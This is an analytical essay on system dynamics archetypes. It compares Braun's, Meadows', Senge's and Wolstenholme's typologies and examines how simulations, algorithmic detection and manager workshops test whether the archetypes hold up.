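Braun's *The System Archetypes* (2002) lists ten archetypes: the eight in Kim's table, accidental adversaries, and the "attractiveness principle". (A year later, Eric Wolstenholme reduced the archetypes to four.) Braun's endnotes are unusually clear about his sources. Unless he says otherwise, the theories and prescribed actions come from Kim, and the applications and seven-step lists come from Kim and Lannon. He adapted accidental adversaries from Kemeny. He wrote the theory and steps for the attractiveness principle himself, building on work by Gene Bellinger, who ran a website on systems thinking. Braun's list therefore depends on Kim's at least as much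 as Senge's depends on Meadows'.

Braun's own contributions are mostly examples and commentary, some of it sceptical. He notes that a firm may have good reasons to lower a goal, for instance because the original forecast was wrong. He also warns that the archetypes are rarely sufficient as models because they leave out variables that matter in a particular organization. The usual advice for escalation is to find a goal that suits both sides, which he notes could lead competitors into antitrust trouble. Kim and Lannon's example of escalation is two airlines that keep matching each other's frequent flyer offers. Passengers benefit from this, and the airlines could break the law by agreeing to stop.

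The attractiveness principle changed meaning over time. Forrester originally used it to explain migration. If a city has cheap housing, plentiful jobs and clean air, people move there until crowding cancels its advantages. In *Urban Dynamics* he multiplied the factors that attract people. If a policy keeps job prospects 25% better than elsewhere, people will keep arriving until the other factors, multiplied together, are 20% worse (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). A city therefore has to choose which drawbacks it will accept.

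Braun applies the name to a firm whose growth faces several limits at once, and uses "attractiveness" to mean the appeal of removing one limit before another. His example is a consulting firm choosing between better computer systems and a larger knowledge base. Both versions have several balancing loops around one source of growth, but in Braun's the manager looks for limits whose removal makes the others easier to deal with, while in Forrester's the mayor should expect newcomers to use up the benefit of any single improvement.

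### Where the America Online story stops

Braun illustrates limits to growth with the internet provider America Online (AOL). AOL had charged by the minute while its competitors offered a flat rate. It then cut its prices and flooded the market with sign-up disks, and demand overwhelmed its network. New subscribers could not connect, and Braun writes that existing ones left in significant numbers.

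The story shows that a successful campaign can overload the service it promotes, but not that the overload determined what happened to the company. AOL had about 8 million subscribers in early 1997, when the busy signals were at their worst. It passed 10 million before the end of the year and kept growing until 2002, when it had more than 26 million. It grew partly because it spent heavily on capacity, as the archetype recommends. The archetype would therefore have fitted either outcome, since a collapse would have illustrated the limit and continued growth illustrates its removal.

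Braun's diagram also leaves out the effect of the new pricing. Under a flat rate, subscribers have no reason to hang up. If the number of subscribers rises by 10% and each spends twice as long online, the load rises by 120%. A manager who saw only the new customers would have misjudged both the cause of the problem and how much capacity to buy.

### Meadows' system traps

Meadows had drafted *Thinking in Systems* by 1993, 15 years before it appeared. It describes eight "system traps", her name for feedback structures that reliably produce trouble, and gives a way out of each.

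| System trap | What goes wrong | Way out | Counterpart in Senge's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy resistance | Several actors pull one stock toward different goals | Stop pushing and look for a goal they can share | Fixes that fail, but only in name |
| Tragedy of the commons | Each user gains from a resource while all share the damage | Educate users, divide the resource or regulate access | Tragedy of the commons |
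| Drift to low performance | Poor results lower the goal | Keep the goal fixed, or base it on the best results | Eroding goals |
| Escalation | Each side tries to outdo the other | Refuse to compete, or negotiate limits | Escalation |
| Success to the successful | Winners gain the means to win again | Diversify, limit the winners' share or level the playing field | Success to the successful |
| Shifting the burden to the intervenor | Outside help weakens the ability to cope without it | Rebuild that ability, then withdraw | Shifting the burden to the intervenor |
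| Rule beating | People obey the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose | Redesign the rule so that ingenuity serves its purpose | None |
| Seeking the wrong goal | People pursue a poor measure of what they want | Choose a measure that reflects the real aim | None |

Meadows gave policy resistance the subtitle "fixes that fail", but it differs in structure from Senge's archetype of that name. One of her examples is Romania, whose government banned most abortions in 1966 to raise the birth rate. Births rose sharply in 1967, then fell back as couples who wanted small families found other ways to avoid having children, including dangerous illegal abortions. In such cases, several balancing loops act on the same stock, and strengthening one makes the others counteract it more strongly. Senge's version needs only one actor, whose fix has a harmful side effect. Negotiation between actors may solve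 the Romanian kind of problem, but it doesn't apply to a firm whose sales promotion overloads its own factory.

Drift to low performance does match eroding goals, and Meadows adds a cause of continuing decline that Senge's two balancing loops lack. Suppose a firm aims for 100 and achieves 60. If it lowers the goal and raises performance equally, both settle at 80, which is an improvement in performance. For a steady decline, something must keep pushing the goal or performance down. In Senge's simulated firm, it was growing demand. Meadows suggests that people pay more attention to bad results than to good ones, so when results fluctuate, a bad month lowers the goal by more than a good month raises it.

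Rule beating and seeking the wrong goal have no counterpart in Senge's book. Meadows illustrates rule beating with a Vermont law that required special permits for housing developments with lots of ten acres or less. Landowners responded by creating unusually many lots slightly larger than ten acres. Seeking the wrong goal requires no evasion, because the balancing loop works as it should but is aimed at the wrong target. A government that measures national security by military spending will get military spending, whether or not the country becomes safer. A loop diagram would not reveal this mistake, so managers who rely on Senge's list could easily miss it.

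Senge's list includes "limits to growth" and "growth and underinvestment", which are not among Meadows' traps. She discusses limits and delays elsewhere in her book, as ordinary features of systems.

### How authors chose their cases

Nearly all of these authors chose cases because they fitted the archetypes. Procter & Gamble and Walmart illustrate an archetype that came from their own dispute, and Braun's account of AOL stops where the case best fits the archetype. The number of cases can also be misleading. Kim and Lannon illustrate the tragedy of the commons with "overgrazing the alternator", whose diagram is nearly identical to that of the power shortage at Cars, Inc., so the two are probably one case.

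Collecting more examples in this way would not help much. If 20 of 100 companies that outgrew their capacity stalled and the other 80 expanded in time, an author looking for illustrations of growth and underinvestment would find 20 good ones. The author could write the same chapter if 80 had stalled, but a manager deciding whether to worry would need to know whether 20% or 80% of such companies stall.

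Some practitioners did look at the successes. In *"Positive" Systems Archetypes*, published in The Systems Thinker, Marilyn Herasymowych and Henry Senko describe how a colleague noticed in 2000 that all ten archetypes were about what goes wrong. They devised ten counterparts, such as "collective agreement", in which people regulate a shared resource and all benefit. Many offices share an IT department without ruining it, so the presence of a shared resource is not enough to predict a tragedy of the commons. But Herasymowych and Senko don't estimate how often each version occurs.

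Kim's dissertation comes closest to avoiding the problem. The team at Cars, Inc. chose its archetypes during the work, before anyone knew how the prototypes would turn out, and Kim could compare the result with the company's earlier programmes. To separate the effect of the archetypes from that of regular meetings and more forgiving managers, he would have needed another volunteer team with similar meetings and managers but no archetypes.

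## Formal analysis and tests of the archetypes

By 2002 the published lists contained eight or ten archetypes, and no principle fixed the number, which puzzled the British system dynamicist Eric Wolstenholme. He and Corben had already looked for a smaller set in *Towards a Core set of Archetypal Structure in System Dynamics* (1993). In *Towards the definition and use of a core set of archetypal structures* (2003), Wolstenholme argued that four types underlie all the rest.

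### Four types from two loops

Wolstenholme starts with someone who acts to achieve something. The action and its intended result form one loop, which is reinforcing if the aim is growth and balancing if the aim is control. The action also provokes a reaction somewhere else, which forms a second loop that can be either reinforcing or balancing. The possible combinations give four types.

| Type | Intended loop | Unintended loop | What happens | Archetypes of this type |
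|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underachievement | Reinforcing | Balancing | Growth stalls | Limits to growth, tragedy of the commons, growth and underinvestment |
| Out of control | Balancing | Reinforcing | The problem returns or gets worse | Fixes that fail, shifting the burden, accidental adversaries |
| Relative achievement | Reinforcing | Reinforcing | One side grows at the other's expense | Success to the successful |
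| Relative control | Balancing | Balancing | Each side's correction undoes the other's | Escalation, eroding goals |

The set is complete by construction, since any two loops must belong to one of the four types. A case that fits the scheme is therefore not evidence for it. The choice of type can also depend on how someone tells the story. In the lecture *Using generic system archetypes to support thinking and modelling*, Wolstenholme (2004) asks why organisations so rarely adopt systemic solutions. He classes this failure first as "underachievement", because expedient measures get in the way, and then as "out of control", because people prefer quick fixes, and he accepts either classification.

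### Hospitals and the boundary

Wolstenholme's more original idea is to draw organizational boundaries on the diagrams. The action usually takes place in one department and the reaction in another, so the person who acts may never see the reaction. He pairs each problem with a "solution archetype", which adds a link that weakens the reaction while the original action goes ahead. The link has to cross the boundary, so it is usually hard to put in place.

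Wolstenholme's example comes from modelling work on the care of older people in Britain. Hospitals respond to rising demand by adding beds and admitting more patients. Some of these patients need care after they leave, from services that also have limited capacity. When those services fill up, the new hospital beds achieve less than planners expected. This is underachievement, and the solution is to expand both kinds of care together. He thinks such a policy takes about 15 years to develop and carry out in Britain.

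Meanwhile, hospital managers look for something they can do alone, so they discharge patients early. This frees beds, but some of the patients come back, so the problem is now out of control. The solution is to choose carefully whom to discharge early and to support those people at home, but that support has to come from the services that were already full.

This is a good use of archetypes because it shows why a sensible manager would choose a poor policy and why the second solution depends on the first, but it does not show that early discharge fails. If early discharge saves two bed-days per patient and each readmitted patient stays for ten, the policy frees beds as long as it causes fewer than one extra readmission for every five early discharges. The lecture gives no readmission figures, and Wolstenholme himself wants quantitative models to back up the diagrams wherever possible.

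### What two loops leave out

Senge's version of shifting the burden has three loops. In *Simulation of Systems Archetypes* (1995), Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson turned his diagram into equations. With the quick remedy, the symptom fell by about 40% and stayed there, while the slow remedy first grew stronger and then withered. Without it, the symptom got worse at first and then fell almost to zero. A manager has to choose between these two paths, and a two-loop diagram that leaves out the slow remedy doesn't show the choice.

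The harm in this archetype is the decline of the slow remedy, so the remedy has to appear in the problem diagram, even if it also belongs in the solution diagram. Wolstenholme could argue for placing it in the latter, since he thinks many archetypes mix up problems and solutions. Reducing growth and underinvestment to two loops also removes an important element, the sliding goal that made so much difference in Senge's simulations.

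Relative control has the opposite fault, because it puts together two archetypes that behave quite differently. In his doctoral thesis, Corben (1995), in *Improving the Accessibility of Modelling for Management Learning*, found that eroding goals and escalation share a structure. Each side has its own balancing loop, and a third loop runs through both sides. The simplest equations for such a structure are:

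dx/dt = a(y − x + s) and dy/dt = b(x − y + s)

For eroding goals, x is performance, y is the goal and s is zero. Performance and the goal move toward each other and meet somewhere in between. For escalation, x and y are the efforts of two rivals, and s is the lead that each of them wants. If the rivals start level, each wants a lead of 10 and each closes half the gap every month, both efforts rise by 5 a month for as long as the rivals can keep this up. The two cases have the same arrows and signs and differ only in the constant s, which isn't part of any loop.

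### Three meanings of "generic"

Lane and Smart had raised a more basic difficulty in 1994. They argued that system dynamicists used "generic structure" for three different ideas:

- A "canonical situation model" describes one kind of situation, as Forrester's market growth model does for firms whose capacity lags behind demand. It carries over both the loops and specific assumptions about customers and managers.
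- An "abstracted micro-structure" is a piece of mathematics, such as the pair of stocks that makes both a pendulum and a factory's workforce swing. It carries over structure alone.
- An "archetype for behavioural insight", such as shifting the burden, carries over a lesson.

The distinction matters because evidence for one kind doesn't support another. A factory may well oscillate like a pendulum, but that isn't evidence of how often firms come to depend on consultants. Corben adds that the archetypes differ in generality. He thinks limits to growth is almost the only one with examples in physical systems, and it is also the most obvious. Growth and underinvestment is more informative, but only about growing companies.

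Lane and Smart mainly object that people are meant to see the world through archetypes, and so cannot question whether a given archetype fits. Senge came close to conceding this in 1985, when he compared archetypes with stock personalities and remarked that people often respond to the type more than to the person in front of them. He thought this might lead to new perceptions, but it could equally lead people to repeat old mistakes.

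"Cannot" seems too strong, because the managers at Cars, Inc. started with the "fixes that fail" archetype and then changed the diagram when they found the reporting delay. But the danger is real. A modeller usually works out what behaviour a structure produces, whereas a user of archetypes sees the behaviour and infers the structure. That inference can be wrong, because many structures can produce a problem that eases and then returns.

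Defenders reply that an archetype is only the start of a model. Corben (1994) built a training method on this idea in *Integrating Archetypes and Generic Models into a Framework for Model Conceptualisation*. A trainee first names the intended loop and the reaction. These determine which of the four types applies, and the trainee then adapts a ready-made simulation of that type and keeps developing the model. Corben avoided the full list of archetypes because he feared that trainees would pick one and stop there.

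His example was a British government department that cut its grants for social housing from 90% of the cost to about 55%. Housing associations borrowed the difference and raised rents, and more tenants claimed housing benefit from another department. The trainee would class this as "fixes that fail". The next step is to ask when the fix fails. Suppose the government saves £35 on a house, and the higher rent then costs it £2 a year in benefit. Ignoring interest, the extra benefit would take more than 17 years to cancel out the saving. Starting with the archetype does no harm here if someone then does this calculation.

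In 1980 Forrester and Senge proposed a stricter test, in which a modeler sets a general model's parameters for one system in the class it represents and checks whether the model still behaves like that system. In 1994 Lane and Smart knew of no published example of this test.

### Arrows and accumulations

George Richardson, a system dynamicist at the University at Albany, had criticised causal loop diagrams since 1976. He objected, among other things, that the usual definition of a plus sign, that both variables move in the same direction, fails when the arrow runs from a flow to a stock. Suppose 40 people catch a disease in one week, 100 in the next and 60 in the third, and nobody recovers. The number of sick people goes from 40 to 140 to 200. In the third week the infection rate falls but the number of sick people still rises, because even a lower rate adds to the stock.

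Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997) pointed out that the fault affects almost every loop, because a complete loop contains at least one stock. A better definition is that a plus means the effect ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. Richardson still preferred plus and minus signs to the letters S and O (for "same" and "opposite") that *The Systems Thinker* had popularised, because a plus can also mean "adds to". The magazine evidently accepted his argument, since its article *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* recommends plus and minus and refers readers to him.

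The larger problem is that the signs of the loops don't determine what a system does, and better labels don't solve it. Forrester agreed. In a 1992 interview in the *McKinsey Quarterly*, he said systems thinking contributes less than 5% of what it takes to understand a system, and he expected the rest to come from building and simulating models. The figure is only his judgement, but it shows how little he thought of archetypes on their own.

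### One diagram, three kinds of behaviour

Limits to growth is a simple case. Let x be the number of customers a firm has and K the number it can serve well. Let r be its monthly growth rate when it has few customers, and τ the number of months before crowding affects growth. Then:

dx/dt = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t−τ)/K)

Customers bring in more customers (the reinforcing loop), and crowding slows growth after a delay (the balancing loop). The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson used this equation for animal populations in 1948. The results below are for r = 0.1, or growth of about 10% a month, starting with few customers.

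| Delay | rτ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | Customer numbers rise smoothly to the limit |
| 10 months | 1.0 | They pass the limit by about 28%, then settle after shrinking swings |
| 20 months | 2.0 | They cycle indefinitely, from about 7% of the limit to almost three times the limit, roughly every seven years |

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the product rτ. Let y be the distance from K. Near the limit, dy/dt is approximately −r·y(t−τ). A smooth approach has the form y = e^(−st), which requires rτ = sτ·e^(−sτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/e, about 0.37, so no smooth approach exists when rτ is larger. For swings to stay the same size, the correction must arrive a quarter of a cycle late, which happens when rτ is π/2, about 1.57. Above that value, small swings grow until they reach a steady cycle.

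All three firms have the same loop diagram. A double bar on one arrow would mark the delay but not its length, and the length determines which remedy works. The standard advice for limits to growth is to raise the limit. In the third firm, doubling K would double the cycle's peaks and troughs, while shortening the delay to 10 months would end the cycle.

### Simulating Senge's archetypes

Corben looked for the simplest simulation that would reproduce the behaviour claimed for each of five archetypes usually drawn with two loops. Only fixes that fail and limits to growth worked with two. Eroding goals and escalation needed three, and success to the successful needed five. He doesn't think this is serious, because a diagram meant to convey an insight can leave loops out. The omission matters more to anyone who tries to build a model from the diagram. One version of limits to growth, with a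 reinforcing loop on one stock and a balancing loop through a second, produced swings that grew explosively.

Corben also found two versions of limits to growth that behave alike until the effort stops. In the first, a firm uses sales staff to support its existing customers. In the second, programmers remove faults from software. When he switched off the growth loop a quarter of the way through, performance in the first version decayed, while the second kept all its gains. A manager considering a budget cut would therefore want to know which version applied.

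Even a single loop may not behave as its type suggests. Richardson's example is a feud between two families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The more Hatfields there are, the more McCoys they kill, and the fewer McCoys are left to kill Hatfields. The loop has two negative links and is therefore reinforcing, yet Richardson showed that both families can dwindle smoothly toward zero. Corben called this an artefact of the starting numbers. He argued that a fair test starts a model in equilibrium and then disturbs it, and under that test the feud model does run away from equilibrium.

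But the model's only equilibrium is one in which both families are dead, so his test cannot describe a feud. The loop amplifies the difference in size between the families. If each has 100 members and they are equally good shots, both shrink at the same rate and neither wins. If one has 100 and the other 99, the larger family has about 14 survivors when the smaller is wiped out, so the difference grows from one to about 14 while both families shrink. Someone who knew only that the loop was reinforcing could easily expect something other than this difference to grow.

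Dowling and colleagues built two models of "fixes that fail", one with the fix as a flow that drains the problem and one with the fix as a stock. Both gave the expected result, and they couldn't say which was more correct. They concluded that even a stronger fix fails in the long run, but that depends on the numbers they used. In the first model, the side effects fade by 10% in each period. If they faded by 50% and every other number stayed the same, the side effects would never catch up and the fix would eliminate the problem, even though the diagram of the loops would be unchanged.

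Later simulations mostly agree with the earlier findings. *The Senge Archetypes* (Haslett, 2017) compared computer models of several archetypes with their loop diagrams and found that simulation gave a more complex understanding. *Forming a General System Dynamics Transition Method between System Archetypes and Simulations* (du Plooy, 2021) simulated four archetypes, using cases such as police action at protests for "fixes that fail" and a forest fire for "limits to growth". All four behaved as predicted in the literature. Nine experienced modellers reviewed the paper's method for turning archetypes into simulations in two rounds. By the second, they supported it on all five main questions, though some worried that it had too many steps.

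These results are good evidence that the archetypes can produce the behaviour their authors describe, which was not obvious from the diagrams. They can't show how often real organisations work this way, because each modeller chose an archetype and then built a model to match it.

### Searching models for archetypes

*Towards the algorithmic detection of archetypal structures in system dynamics* (Schoenenberger, Schmid and Schwaninger, 2015) describes two algorithms that look for Wolstenholme's four types in models built for other purposes. The paper applies the algorithms to a model of maintenance and to *World Dynamics*, Forrester's 1971 model of population, industry and pollution.

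In a later paper on the method, *Structural Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, Schoenenberger, Schmid and colleagues (2021) treat a model as a network in which each link has a sign of +1 or −1. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the sign of its overall effect. Each link also has a delay score of 1 if it acts at once, 2 if it starts from a stock and 4 if the modeller specified a significant delay. Adding the scores along each of two paths shows roughly which acts first. They examined two models, and the whole procedure, which includes two other tools, seemed more useful for the more complex one.

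The method removes some of the guesswork from finding archetypes and can help modellers see where to add a solution link. But it uses only the model's structure, so it cannot show which loops matter at a given time. Large models can also produce many matches. If 20 loops pass through one policy, they form 190 pairs, and every pair belongs to one of the four types. Wolstenholme warns against treating each pair as an archetype and requires that a deliberate policy drive it. Even when a pair meets this requirement, the match shows only that the modeller included such loops in the model.

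Artificial intelligence may extend the search to written accounts. Garde (2025) presented RIEGEL, a tool that compares feedback structures and infers archetypes, in the system dynamics conference poster *A Hybrid-Intelligence Cognitive Companion for Archetype Discovery and Dynamic System Simulation*. Garde also reports that recurring structures mirror the golden ratio, but this has no obvious bearing on whether the tool picks the right archetype. A more useful test would give the tool descriptions of systems whose structure modellers already know, including some that fit no archetype.

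### Can managers carry a lesson across?

Researchers could test whether archetypes improve decisions by randomly assigning managers to lessons in archetypes, lessons in simulation or neither, then giving them all the same unfamiliar problems. Corben made much less formal observations that bear on this question during two years of three-day courses. He saw managers learn the software within hours and rebuild a model from a map and a written description. Most then struggled to draw a simple two-loop model from a newspaper article, a step that archetypes are supposed to make easier. He could not measure their performance.

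He also ran a workshop for nine logistics managers from one manufacturing group. They began with the Beer Game, in which players run the four stages of a supply chain and tend to over-order because they forget about goods already in the pipeline. Customers never wanted more than 8 units a week, but the factory's orders reached 40. In the discussion afterwards, the managers all said they knew they needed to manage the pipeline. They then worked in four groups on a model of staff recruitment, where the pipeline was people in training, and only one group solved it without help.

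Later in the workshop, random orders produced what looked like seasonal cycles in a simulated supply chain, and none of the managers could explain them. The cause was resonance, in which a system amplifies disturbances of a certain frequency. The managers all knew about resonance from their engineering backgrounds, but they had not expected it outside a machine. Nine people without a comparison group provide weak evidence, and the workshop taught simulation, not archetypes. Still, the managers missed a familiar principle in a new setting within a day or so, which is a problem for any method that relies on people recognising familiar structures in new places.
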